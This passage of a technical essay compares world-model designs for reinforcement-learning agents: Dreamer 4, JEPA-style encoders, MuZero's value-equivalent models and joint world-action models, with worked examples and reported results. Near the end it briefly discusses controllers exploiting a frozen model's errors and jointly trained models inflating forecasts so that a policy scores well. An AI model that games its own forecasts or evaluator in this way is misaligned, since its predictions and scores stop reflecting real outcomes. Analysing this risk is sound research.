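| 2 | Errors in forecasts, imitated actions and predicted rewards | Transformer, policy head and reward head |
| 3 | Errors in predicted value, and whether actions beat expectations | Value head and policy head |

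The world model is separate from the agent at the end of phase 1. It stops being separate in phase 2, when training on the imitation loss changes the same transformer that makes the forecasts. In phase 3, reinforcement learning changes only the heads.

Phase 3 can train the whole transformer, though it doesn't by default. Hafner and colleagues note that doing so brings small additional benefits but takes more computation. The losses for forecasting, imitation and reward prediction must then stay active to preserve the transformer's existing abilities. If this is right, reinforcement learning alone would degrade the forecasts.

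### One-way attention

Although Dreamer 4's policy and world model share a transformer, one rule keeps the current task out of the forecasts. A transformer updates each token with information from other tokens, in a step called *attention*. Leaving out some details, the update for token $i$ is

$$x_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information available from token $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight it receives. In Dreamer 4, $\alpha_{ij}$ is always zero if $j$ is an agent token and $i$ is an image or action token. The agent tokens can therefore read everything, but no other kind of token can read them.

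Suppose the screen shows a tree and the next action is a step to the left. The forecast is the same whether the task is to mine a log or to find a diamond, because no layer passes the task to the tokens that produce it. The task can change the imagined future only through the actions the policy chooses.

Without this rule, the transformer could learn to predict a pickaxe from the task alone, regardless of which keys the policy presses, because a pickaxe usually appears soon in recordings of people crafting one. A policy that practised in that model might never learn to craft a pickaxe.

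However, the rule only restricts how the forecast is computed. During training, the policy head's errors depend on the agent tokens, which depend on the image tokens they read, so the imitation loss changes the weights that process the images. Learning to imitate people in phase 2 can therefore change the forecast, even though the forecast can't depend on the agent's current task. One way to measure this would be to compare forecasts from before and after phase 2 on the same recordings.

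The choice of training data could also let the goal influence the model's predictions. From phase 2 onwards, half of the training sequences show someone completing one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues apply the imitation loss only to this half, and the forecasting loss only to sequences drawn evenly from all the recordings, to avoid optimistic forecasts. The corridor log led to such forecasts because it kept only the quickest runs.

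### What happened in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, starting in random worlds with nothing in the inventory. These are the percentages of episodes in which the agents obtained three of the items:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
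| Imitation, starting from the world model (phase 2) | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Full Dreamer 4 (phase 3) | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game, but it succeeded in only 7 of 1,000 episodes, and with the help of a fixed list of subtasks, from mining ten logs to obtaining the diamond. Its results for the iron pickaxe are more informative because it succeeded more often. Practice inside the world model raised the success rate for the pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The model's forecasts were therefore accurate enough for the policy to learn something that worked in the real game.

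The table also shows why an engineer might want the policy and the model to share parameters. A policy trained by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes when training started from scratch and in 16.9% when it started from the world model. But the policy can share the model's parameters without changing them. A policy head on top of a frozen transformer might get much of the same benefit, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller benefited greatly from a predictor it couldn't change.

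Success at mining doesn't show whether the forecasts would hold for a different agent. Letting a person play inside the model is a better test of content. Hafner and colleagues gave a human player 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's generated world and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. Oasis fails on content here because its forecasts seem to follow what players usually build instead of what this player did.

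Dreamer 4 can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. The human test measured whether a task was possible in the generated video, which is a looser standard than matching the real game frame by frame.

### How much video needs action labels?

The earlier case for a separate world model relied partly on the hope that it could learn mostly from plain video. Dreamer 4 tests this directly. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' actions for only some of those hours, with a placeholder for the rest.

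They then generated 16 frames from recorded actions and compared them with the real video. One measure, PSNR, depends on the error in each pixel, and the other, SSIM, compares local patterns in the images. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model that received no actions and 100% is the score of a model that received all of them:

| Actions supplied in training | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
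| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Ordinary Minecraft world only, tested in two other worlds | 76% | 80% |

So 100 hours of labelled play, about 4% of the total, provided most of the benefit. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the model received video from all parts of the game but actions only for the ordinary world of forests and oceans. It still learned much of what the controls do in the Nether and the End, two regions with different terrain and blocks. It needed the video from these regions, because a model trained without video of the Nether generated poor forecasts there.

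These results support training a model on video first and connecting it to an agent's controls later. They also show that a model can apply some of what it learns about actions in places where it has no action data. But 16 frames last only 0.8 seconds, and all the video came from one game with one set of controls. Ordinary internet video involves many bodies and cameras, and Hafner and colleagues leave it to future work.

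### Successors in 2026

Developers have begun to release Dreamer 4's parts separately. Noqta (2026) reports that a small team published OpenDreamer, an open reproduction with the full training pipeline, on 20 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Dreamer-MC* contains only code for running a Minecraft world model, which a person can steer without an agent. Hugging Face's *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* is a small reproduction for a task in which a cup has to catch a ball. It stores the policy and value heads from phase 3 in a 7 MB file, which loads on top of a 507 MB file containing the world model and the heads from phase 2. Someone can therefore replace the heads trained by reinforcement learning without changing the forecasts, but imitation learning has already adjusted the transformer that makes those forecasts.

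DreamerV3 also remains in use. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on controlling agile quadrotor drones, treats it as the representative framework for learning in imagination. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) keeps the general approach but uses a world model that predicts abstract states without reconstructing images. This version matches a Dreamer baseline on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-like game.

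Other developers instead combine prediction and action in one model. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, which proposes actions and predicts what the agent would see after taking them. Agima first learns both jobs through supervised training. Reinforcement learning then uses success at the task to teach it when to imagine another plan and which alternatives to consider.

Agima's forecasts can still be inspected, but the model isn't separate in training, because the reward adjusts the same network that makes them. Rewarding success at the task at least avoids directly rewarding flattering forecasts. But it doesn't directly reward accuracy either, so errors that don't affect the agent's choices can persist, as they did in the corridor robot's table.

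## Can the processing of inputs and outputs be split from prediction?

In the corridor, an encoder that received only the current image had to give cells 2, 3 and 4 the same description. No dynamics model could then forecast that one more step from cell 4 would reach the end. The encoder determines both which facts reach the dynamics model and the coordinates used to represent them. If one encoder numbers the cells from the left and another from the right, a step to the right adds 1 under the first and subtracts 1 under the second. The two encoders carry the same information, but a dynamics model trained with one gives wrong forecasts with the other.

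### What the encoder keeps

Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder and Dreamer 4's frozen tokeniser both learned by reconstructing images. A reconstruction loss penalises errors in every pixel, so the encoder tends to keep whatever covers a lot of the picture. A ball that covers 16 pixels of a 64-by-64 image makes up only 0.4% of it, so the encoder can drop the ball with little increase in the loss, even if the game is about catching it. Reconstruction also rewards keeping detail that nobody can forecast. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

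They use *joint-embedding prediction* instead. The encoder turns two parts of a video, such as the present frame and the next one, into latent states, and a predictor predicts one latent state from the other. The loss doesn't compare images, so the encoder can leave out the grass, but it can also leave out everything else by giving every input the same latent state.

Suppose the world contains a quantity $x$ that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and receives random noise $w_t$ with variance 1, so $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t$. The encoder outputs $z = cx$, where training can adjust the scale $c$. The best forecast of the next latent state is $0.9z$, with average squared error $c^2$, so halving $c$ cuts the error to a quarter. At $c = 0$ the forecast is perfect but the latent state contains no information, which researchers call *representational collapse*. Reconstruction guards against this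 because no decoder can rebuild different images from the same latent state.

There are several ways to prevent collapse without reconstruction. V-JEPA 2 computes the targets with a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's, and it blocks the loss from adjusting the targets directly. DINO-WM, an earlier system, uses a frozen image encoder called DINOv2, so the forecasting loss can't change the latent states at all. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and the predictor together, with one extra term in the loss:

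$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the forecast and $Z$ is a batch of latent states. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection that departs from a bell curve with variance 1. This rules out shrinking. In the example, $x$ has a variance of about 5.3, so $c$ has to be about 0.44 and the error can't fall below 0.19.

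The extra term keeps the latent states spread out, but it doesn't determine which facts they contain. For example, a second, independent quantity $y$ might keep only 0.5 of its value at each step. If $x$ and $y$ both have a variance of 1, the unavoidable error is 0.19 for $x$ and 0.75 for $y$. If the latent state has room for only one number, training will keep $x$, even if $y$ is the position of the object the robot has to grasp.

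Real latent states can hold much more information, but *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) still finds that encoders trained with SIGReg omit physical information needed for planning, which it calls "physical representation laziness". Extra training on physical quantities improved forecasts and planning, especially when data was scarce, but someone has to know in advance which quantities matter. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) instead requires the latent states to retain enough information to recover the agent's action. In the corridor, this would preserve the robot's position, since a change of cell shows which way the robot stepped. But it doesn't train the encoder to keep information about an oncoming car that the agent's actions don't affect.

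Training the encoder and the dynamics together lets each adapt to the other. LeWorldModel encodes an image as a latent state of only 192 numbers and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It also does better than DINO-WM at Push-T and at moving a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions, where DINO-WM's much more broadly trained encoder may help. LeWorldModel also does worse in a simple two-room maze, and Maes and colleagues suggest that the maze has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve.

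They also measured the prediction error when they tampered with a scene. The error jumped when an object teleported, but a sudden change of colour had no significant effect. The latent states therefore seem to track position more reliably than colour. This suits a robot that pushes blocks but could be a problem for one that sorts them by colour.

LeWorldModel is trained separately from any policy, because neither of its losses involves reward or imitation. However, its encoder and predictor are not separate from each other.

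### Why a new encoder needs new dynamics

Take $x$ and $y$ again, without the random nudges. In the original coordinates, the dynamics model is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros mean that neither quantity affects the other. Now suppose another encoder rotates the axes by 45 degrees and outputs $u = (x-y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (x+y)/\sqrt{2}$. The same world now has the dynamics

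$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix}$$

If $x = 10$ and $y = 4$, the first model forecasts 9 and 2. The second encoder outputs $u \approx 4.24$ and $v \approx 9.90$, and the second model forecasts 4.95 and 7.78, which convert back to 9 and 2. The forecasts are identical, but the second model's matrix no longer shows that the world consists of two independent parts.

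If an engineer installs the new encoder but keeps the old dynamics model, the model multiplies $u$ by 0.9 and $v$ by 0.5. Its forecast is 6.2 and 0.8 when converted back. Neither component is faulty, and the interface still accepts and returns two numbers.

Training doesn't necessarily favour one set of axes over another. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that, in an idealised Gaussian world, this kind of joint-embedding training recovers the true quantities only up to a rotation or reflection. Two training runs could therefore produce equally good encoders with incompatible coordinates. Engineers can translate between the coordinates if they know how they differ, but otherwise they have to retrain the dynamics. *PhiJEPA* (2026), for instance, trains a new world model for each of the six frozen encoders it compares on Push-T.

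The choice of latent coordinates can change what an agent does. Suppose a planner picks the plan whose predicted result is closest to the goal in latent space, and the goal is at (0, 0). Plan A would end at (3, 0) and plan B at (0, 4), so the planner picks A. Rotating the coordinates preserves these distances, so it doesn't change the choice. But if a new encoder doubles the first coordinate, A ends 6 units away and B still ends 4 away, so the planner picks B, even if the dynamics model has been retrained to predict exactly the same events.

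A dynamics model depends on its encoder more than the encoder depends on it. Engineers can use an encoder without its dynamics model, as *JEPA-VLA* (2026) does by adding the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder to a robot policy. They can also replace the dynamics model and keep the encoder, provided they train the replacement on that encoder's latent states. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (2026) presents a physics-based dynamics module designed to be swapped in this way while keeping the existing input and output components.

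Engineers can also measure the two components' errors separately. Suppose a decoder that reads a block's position from a latent state is 3 mm off when given the encoding of the real next image and 5 mm off when given the forecast. Roughly, only the extra 2 mm comes from the predictor. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) separates errors this way with a frozen decoder, then improves the one-step forecasts by further training. Planning improved at first and then levelled off, and the largest gains in accuracy brought the smallest gains in planning. Engineers therefore can't assume that tuning the predictor alone will improve the agent.

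### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 is the most prominent attempt to train the encoder first and add the effects of actions later. In the first stage, Assran and colleagues hid patches of video and trained an encoder and a predictor to predict the latent states of those patches. The largest encoder had about a billion parameters.

They then froze the encoder and trained the 300-million-parameter predictor that takes actions as input, producing V-JEPA 2-AC. The 62 hours of robot recordings show a Franka arm under human control and include failed attempts. An action is a change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. One loss measures the error of the next forecast, and another measures the error after the predictor runs on its own output for two steps.

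The system plans towards a picture of the goal and replans after each action. Assran and colleagues tested it on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task per laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had learned by imitation from over a million robot recordings, and which they trained further on the Franka data:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
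|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also tested Cosmos, a model that generates video, in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and completed the task in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. This supports planning with latent states rather than generated video, but it doesn't show that the training objective caused the difference, because the models also differ in other ways and V-JEPA 2-AC was fast enough to consider ten times as many candidate actions.

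V-JEPA 2-AC passes the tests for separation in interface and training. Its success with new goals in new rooms is also some evidence of separation in content. But the robot was the same type as in the recordings, and the planner was limited to movements of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the data.

The pick-and-place tasks also needed more help than the table shows. A person supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the system worked toward each picture in turn, switching on a fixed schedule. It can't yet plan the whole task from the final picture alone, because errors accumulate in longer rollouts and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

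The model is also sensitive to the camera's position, because it has to infer from the image which way the robot's axes point, and the robot's base often isn't in view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. This is like the corridor encoders that number the cells from opposite ends, except that here moving a camera can change the coordinates.

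A frozen encoder also limits everything built on it, because the new predictor can't recover details that the encoder has dropped. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the encoder's training so that the loss covers visible patches as well as hidden ones and applies at several depths of the network. The success rate for grasping was 20 percentage points higher than with V-JEPA 2-AC, which suggests that the original encoder lacked some of the spatial detail that grasping requires.

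### Computing the state and drawing it separately

On the output side, a system that generates pictures may or may not use them to predict what happens next. According to *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), most video generators have no compact, explicit state, so the sequence of past frames has to serve as one. If a wall comes out slightly crooked in one frame, the next frame starts from a crooked wall. Recent frames may also lack some facts. *Marionette* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of logic circuits built by players in Minecraft, where whether a lamp is on depends on the state of the whole circuit rather than on the pixels near the lamp.

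The alternative is to compute the state in one component and draw it in another:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t = R(s_t, o_{<t})$$

The renderer $R$ uses its earlier frames $o_{<t}$ to keep the appearance consistent, but no frame appears in the equation for the next state. In *AgentGarten* (2026), $f$ is a program running in a simulation engine, so errors in the pictures can't accumulate in the state. These errors can still affect the state if an agent looks at the pictures and chooses a different action. Engineers can replay a recorded run and render it from another camera or in another style without changing what happened. *PlayGen2* (2026) uses the same one-way arrangement, from state to frames, with a learned model of the state.

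Marionette tests how much this helps. It simulates a fight between a hunter and a monster from a commercial video game, using 276 numbers to describe their movements, poses and weapons. One network chooses each fighter's next action, and another computes the resulting poses. A program with no learned parameters draws the two skeletons, and a video model turns the drawing into realistic footage. Because the first network chooses the hunter's actions, the dynamics include a default policy for the hunter, but a player can easily replace it by overwriting those actions.

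When Meng and colleagues let the system run freely, the fighters drifted 21.2 metres apart, compared with about 5 metres in recorded fights, and a body sank into the ground in a third of frames. Because the positions are explicit, these faults were easy to measure and to trace to the predicted state. Two rules, one to keep bodies above the terrain and one to limit the distance between the fighters, cut ground penetration by 66% and kept the fighters together without any change to the video model.

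The split removes the pictures as a source of accumulating error, but a learned dynamics model still runs on its own predictions. The two rules correct some of the resulting errors without making the learned dynamics more accurate. The split had little effect on picture quality. The video model scored 831 with predicted poses and 799 with recorded ones on a measure of distance from real footage, where lower is better.

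*Programmable World Model* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces learned dynamics with game rules that a coding agent writes and a small engine executes. The engine tracks things that aren't visible on camera, such as a character's health. On the researchers' own benchmark of combat scenes, the rendered video showed the number of living characters with 94% accuracy and their deaths with 98% accuracy. These figures measure whether the renderer follows the engine, not whether the rules resemble any real environment.

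In this system, the engine describes each character as a box with a position, size and orientation, plus labels such as "dead". When a character falls, the engine moves the box and the video model predicts how the limbs move, so the video model still does some of the prediction. A full skeleton would give the engine more control, but the engine would have to compute every joint, and suitable training data would be harder to obtain. Boxes are enough for a game in which only the death matters, but an agent can't use them to determine whether a falling hand will knock over a glass.

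Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Modular World Model*, propose dividing the system further, with separate modules for geometry, materials, appearance, lighting, physics and rendering. They argue that an error in the picture can then be traced to the module responsible. For example, they would attribute drifting colours to the appearance module and an object taking the wrong path to the physics module. They offer no experiments, and many errors could have more than one source. A shadow in the wrong place could come from the geometry or the lighting, and an object could take the wrong path because the material module got its stiffness wrong. Meng and colleagues' method is more reliable. They run the same renderer on recorded and predicted states and compare the results.

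They can do this because their game recordings include the 276 numbers for each frame alongside the video. A robot in a kitchen has no such record. Huang and colleagues use an existing 3D detector to estimate the starting boxes from a single image, so if the detector misses an object, the engine starts without it.

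## What happens when the model is trained to serve the policy?

The combat engine in *Programmable World Model* tracks a character's health but not the position of its fingers. Its designers could choose what to leave out because they wrote the rules of the game. A learned model also has to leave things out because its parameters and data are limited, and if it is trained with a loss that penalises every wrong prediction equally, it may keep the wrong details. This is the main argument against strict separation. If an agent uses its model only to choose actions, engineers can train the model to be accurate where those choices depend on it and accept errors elsewhere.

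### Right values from wrong predictions

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, work out which errors such a model can afford. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ in the real environment, and let $\tilde v_\pi(s)$ be the value calculated from the model's transitions and rewards. The model is *value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi \in \Pi$$

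Only values appear in this condition, so the model can predict the wrong next state as long as the values come out right.

Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with probability 0.5 each, the run ends there, and both outcomes are worth 10. The action's true value is 10. A model that always predicts A also gives 10, although it is wrong half the time. If B becomes worth 0, the true value falls to 5, but the model still gives 10. An agent that plans with this model will then prefer this action to one that reliably earns 7.

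The model therefore fails the test for separation in content when the goal changes, but its errors do no harm while the goal stays the same. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is value equivalent for every policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. In the corridor with the flickering lamp, such a model could predict that the lamp is always off, because deliveries don't depend on the lamp. Grimm and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that, with the same limited capacity, models trained for value equivalence can outperform models trained in the classical way.

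The proof needs a large set of policies. If $\Pi$ leaves out just one policy and that policy is the only optimal one, the model can underestimate its value, and the planner will then choose a worse policy.

A stricter version of value equivalence checks the model one step at a time. It uses the *Bellman operator*, which adds the reward for one step to the value expected afterwards:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

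Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The model must match the environment's result for a chosen set of such functions. A function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to B would expose the faulty model, because the true average is 0.5 and the model's is 1. If the requirement covers every policy and every function, only a perfect model passes. Engineers can therefore choose how much of the world the model has to get right, from the values for one policy up to every transition.

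### MuZero's three losses

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known system with a model of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched for good moves using the rules of the game. MuZero instead searches with a model it learns, and it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three networks. The first is an encoder, and the second is a dynamics model that also predicts the reward for each step. The third takes a latent state and returns its value and a *policy prior*, which is a first estimate of how likely the agent should be to choose each action. *Monte Carlo tree search* then tries many short sequences of actions in the model and returns to the promising ones more often. The agent chooses its action according to how often the search tried each action.

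During training, MuZero encodes a state from a recorded run and feeds the recorded actions through the dynamics model for $K$ steps. The loss adds up three errors at each step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k}\left(\mathcal{L}_k^{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_k^{\text{value}} + \mathcal{L}_k^{\text{policy}}\right)$$

The reward loss compares the predicted reward with the one the agent received. The value loss compares the predicted value with the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the value after those steps. The policy loss compares the policy prior with the share of the search's tries that went to each action. No loss compares the predicted latent state with the next observation.

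All three losses train the encoder and the dynamics model together with the rest of the system. MuZero fails the test for separation in training because the policy loss adjusts the dynamics model to reproduce the search's choices. The model passes the interface test, since anyone can give it a latent state and an action, but it has no decoder to show what it predicts.

### How far can MuZero's model be trusted?

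Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss puts an upper limit on a measure of the model's departure from value equivalence. Jinke He and colleagues tested how close trained models come to value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then measured each model's value error, the difference between the total reward it predicted for a sequence of actions and the total the real game gave. In Cart Pole, for example, a model that predicts 5 points for a sequence that earns 8 has a value error of 3.

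The models' errors were close to zero over short sequences of the agent's own actions, but grew steadily with the length of the sequence, even within the 5 or 10 steps the models had trained on. The models therefore weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

He and colleagues also evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's value error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also had large value errors for the same agent's later, better policy. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gets that policy's value wrong.

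They then measured how well a search performed when it relied on the model as much as possible. They removed the value network from the search and estimated the value of later states with random rollouts in the model. In one version, the policy prior guided the search. In the other, which they call free search, every action started with equal weight:

| Game | Training steps | Free search | Search guided by the policy prior |
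|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 100,000 | Worked to some degree, but much worse than with the true rules | Somewhat better than the prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | 1 million | Failed completely | Somewhat better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | 500,000 | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

The prior helps because it keeps the search close to what the agent usually does, where the model is most accurate. At each point, the search tries the action with the highest score:

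$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value, $\pi(a)$ is its prior probability, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose two actions have the same estimated value, but the prior gives one 0.99 and the other 0.01. The search will try the first action about 100 times before it tries the second. With equal priors, it would try the second action right after the first. If the model badly overrates the second action, a search of 50 tries with the uneven prior won't encounter the error, but a search with equal priors will encounter it almost at once.

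MuZero's strong play is therefore weak evidence that its model is accurate in general. He et al. suggest that the model may mainly help the system represent values and policies, and may leave little scope for finding better policies by search. This matters for separation in content, because an agent with different habits would lose the prior's protection.

### Later tests

These experiments covered the original MuZero, and later variants add other losses. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) trains a MuZero agent whose model also predicts the raw state of the game and is penalized for differences between the predicted and real states. The added loss makes the model cover features that don't affect reward. Its predicted states were accurate apart from slight blurring.

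A world model that predicts observations still depends on the policy. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares two world models during policy training in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. One stayed fixed, and the other kept learning alongside the policy. The fixed model predicted 81% of the simulator's responses exactly early in training, but only 68% later. The model that kept learning stayed between 84% and 86%. It also predicted 73–75% of the steps that ended an episode, compared with about half for the fixed model.

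The comparison is limited because each model was judged on the situations its own policy reached, and only one run used a fixed model. Still, the result fits the pattern in MuZero and suggests that a frozen model goes out of date as the policy improves. Engineers can avoid this, while still training the model separately from the policy, by continuing to update it on new recordings, as DreamerV3 does.

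The source of the plans matters too. Controllers can exploit a frozen model's errors, as the Doom player did. *CriticJEPA* (2026) finds that a frozen latent world model can still distinguish between plans that another component proposes, but that the model's rankings are uninformative among plans that a gradient search has optimised against it. Like MuZero's policy prior, an outside source of proposals can help avoid plans that the model evaluates badly.

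### A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

*Objective mismatch* is the gap between what a model is trained to do and what would make it useful to the agent. A lower average prediction error doesn't guarantee better control.

Take the corridor robot's choice between walking from cell 1, which yields −5, and summoning a porter for −6. Suppose that the lamp is on 90% of the time, and that two models estimate this probability and the chance that a step succeeds:

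| | Step succeeds | Lamp is on | Average error | Predicted value of walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.9 | – | −5 |
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −5 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −6.7 |

Model 2 has half the average error of model 1, but a robot that uses it will summon the porter unnecessarily. A loss that gave more weight to the robot's steps would favour model 1. But model 2 may be more useful if the owner later wants the robot to inspect labels by lamplight.

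A similar problem arises with generated video. *WMPO* (2025) trains robot policies inside a video world model. In one of its examples, the robot has to fit a square onto a stick. The forecast was accurate until the final frame, which failed to show the square getting stuck. An average over all the frames would give this video a good score, although the model got the outcome wrong. Such cases were relatively rare in the validation data, and the model usually predicted correctly that a misaligned square wouldn't fit.

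The mismatch also affects separately trained models, as the earlier comparison of one-step accuracy with planning suggested. This is a reason to let the task influence what the model learns, but engineers can limit that influence to a reward-prediction loss, as in DreamerV3.

### One model for forecasts and actions

World-action models learn to generate both the future and the actions, the opposite of strict separation. Lu and colleagues divide them into two groups. *Joint prediction* models generate the future and the actions in one process. *Plan-then-act* models first generate the future, often as video, and then use inverse dynamics to infer which actions would produce it.

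*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains why robotics researchers have moved towards joint designs. Traditionally, a small policy network received the world model's latent state, and the prediction loss never adjusted the policy's parameters. In a design that passes predicted frames to a separate action component, errors in the video reach the actions uncorrected, and the video generator doesn't learn from bad actions. In a joint model, each task trains parameters that the other uses, and the model can still learn from video without action labels.

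Joint training doesn't have to slow the robot down. Lu and colleagues describe recent systems that learn to predict video during training but, once running, generate actions without producing the video first. By contrast, a planner that simulates many alternatives has to spend time on each one.

Some agents also use a separate world model badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a world model to query and found that the agents hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted the results. An agent that hasn't learned when to consult a world model gets little benefit from it, even if the model is accurate and has a clean interface.

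Lu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a world model should accurately predict whatever happens, while a policy should bring about high reward. If the two are separate, engineers can keep training the world model on new data and use it as a simulator or planner. Lu and colleagues warn that training the two together may lead the world model to generate overly optimistic futures, which the policy then exploits.

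They don't test this, but it could happen. Suppose a badly aligned gripper picks up a cup 20% of the time, and training rewards actions whose forecasts show success. If training can also change the forecasts, it can improve the score by aligning the gripper or by raising the forecast to 90% while the gripper stays misaligned. A policy that practises in a frozen model can exploit only the model's existing errors, but here training can create new ones.

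The risk depends on the training losses. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains foresight and policy together in a language agent, but it also rewards the agent for accurately estimating its chance of success. An agent that estimates 90% for plans that succeed 20% of the time would lose reward. This creates pressure to correct optimistic forecasts, even though the model isn't trained separately from the policy.

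*Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (Han and Yilmaz, 2026) adds an inverse dynamics head to a world model, so that it learns to predict actions as well as observations. The model still keeps its own interface, and a separate policy then trains using the model as a simulator.

### Does learning to act improve the forecasts?

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, test joint training with a system called OneWM. It has a video component, which starts from a pretrained video generator with about 5 billion parameters, and an action component. The two exchange information through attention, and training adds their losses together:

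$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_v \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$$

The numbers $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_a$ set the weight of each loss. Both components generate their output by removing noise. In some training examples, the system receives the recorded actions intact and predicts only the video that follows, as an ordinary world model would. In others, noise covers all the actions, and the system has to recover them while it predicts the video. In a third kind, the system receives the first few actions and predicts the rest.

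Su and colleagues compared OneWM with two versions that never predict video from intact actions. In one, the video component can't access the actions at all, and in the other it receives only noisy ones. These are the percentages of simulated robot tasks that each version completed:

| What the video component receives | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No actions | 92.5 | 53.4 | 28.3 |
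| Noisy actions only | 92.6 | 52.5 | – |
| Intact, partly noisy or noisy actions (OneWM) | 95.0 | 59.3 | 36.7 |

LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions of the LIBERO tasks, for example by moving the camera. OneWM's advantage there over the version without access to actions was largest when the images were noisy (67% against 50%), but it did slightly worse than that version when the lighting changed. Another world-action model, Fast-WAM, did better than OneWM on the standard LIBERO tasks, with 97.6%, but worse on LIBERO-Plus, with 49.7%.

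These results support training a policy alongside a model that learns the consequences of specified actions. They don't show that joint training is better than separate training, because all three versions train video and actions together.

Su and colleagues also report that learning to generate actions made OneWM's predicted video more faithful. The earlier results they cite are mixed. Joint training improved both tasks in WorldVLA, but learning to predict actions slightly reduced video quality in Cosmos 3. The effect may depend on the architecture.

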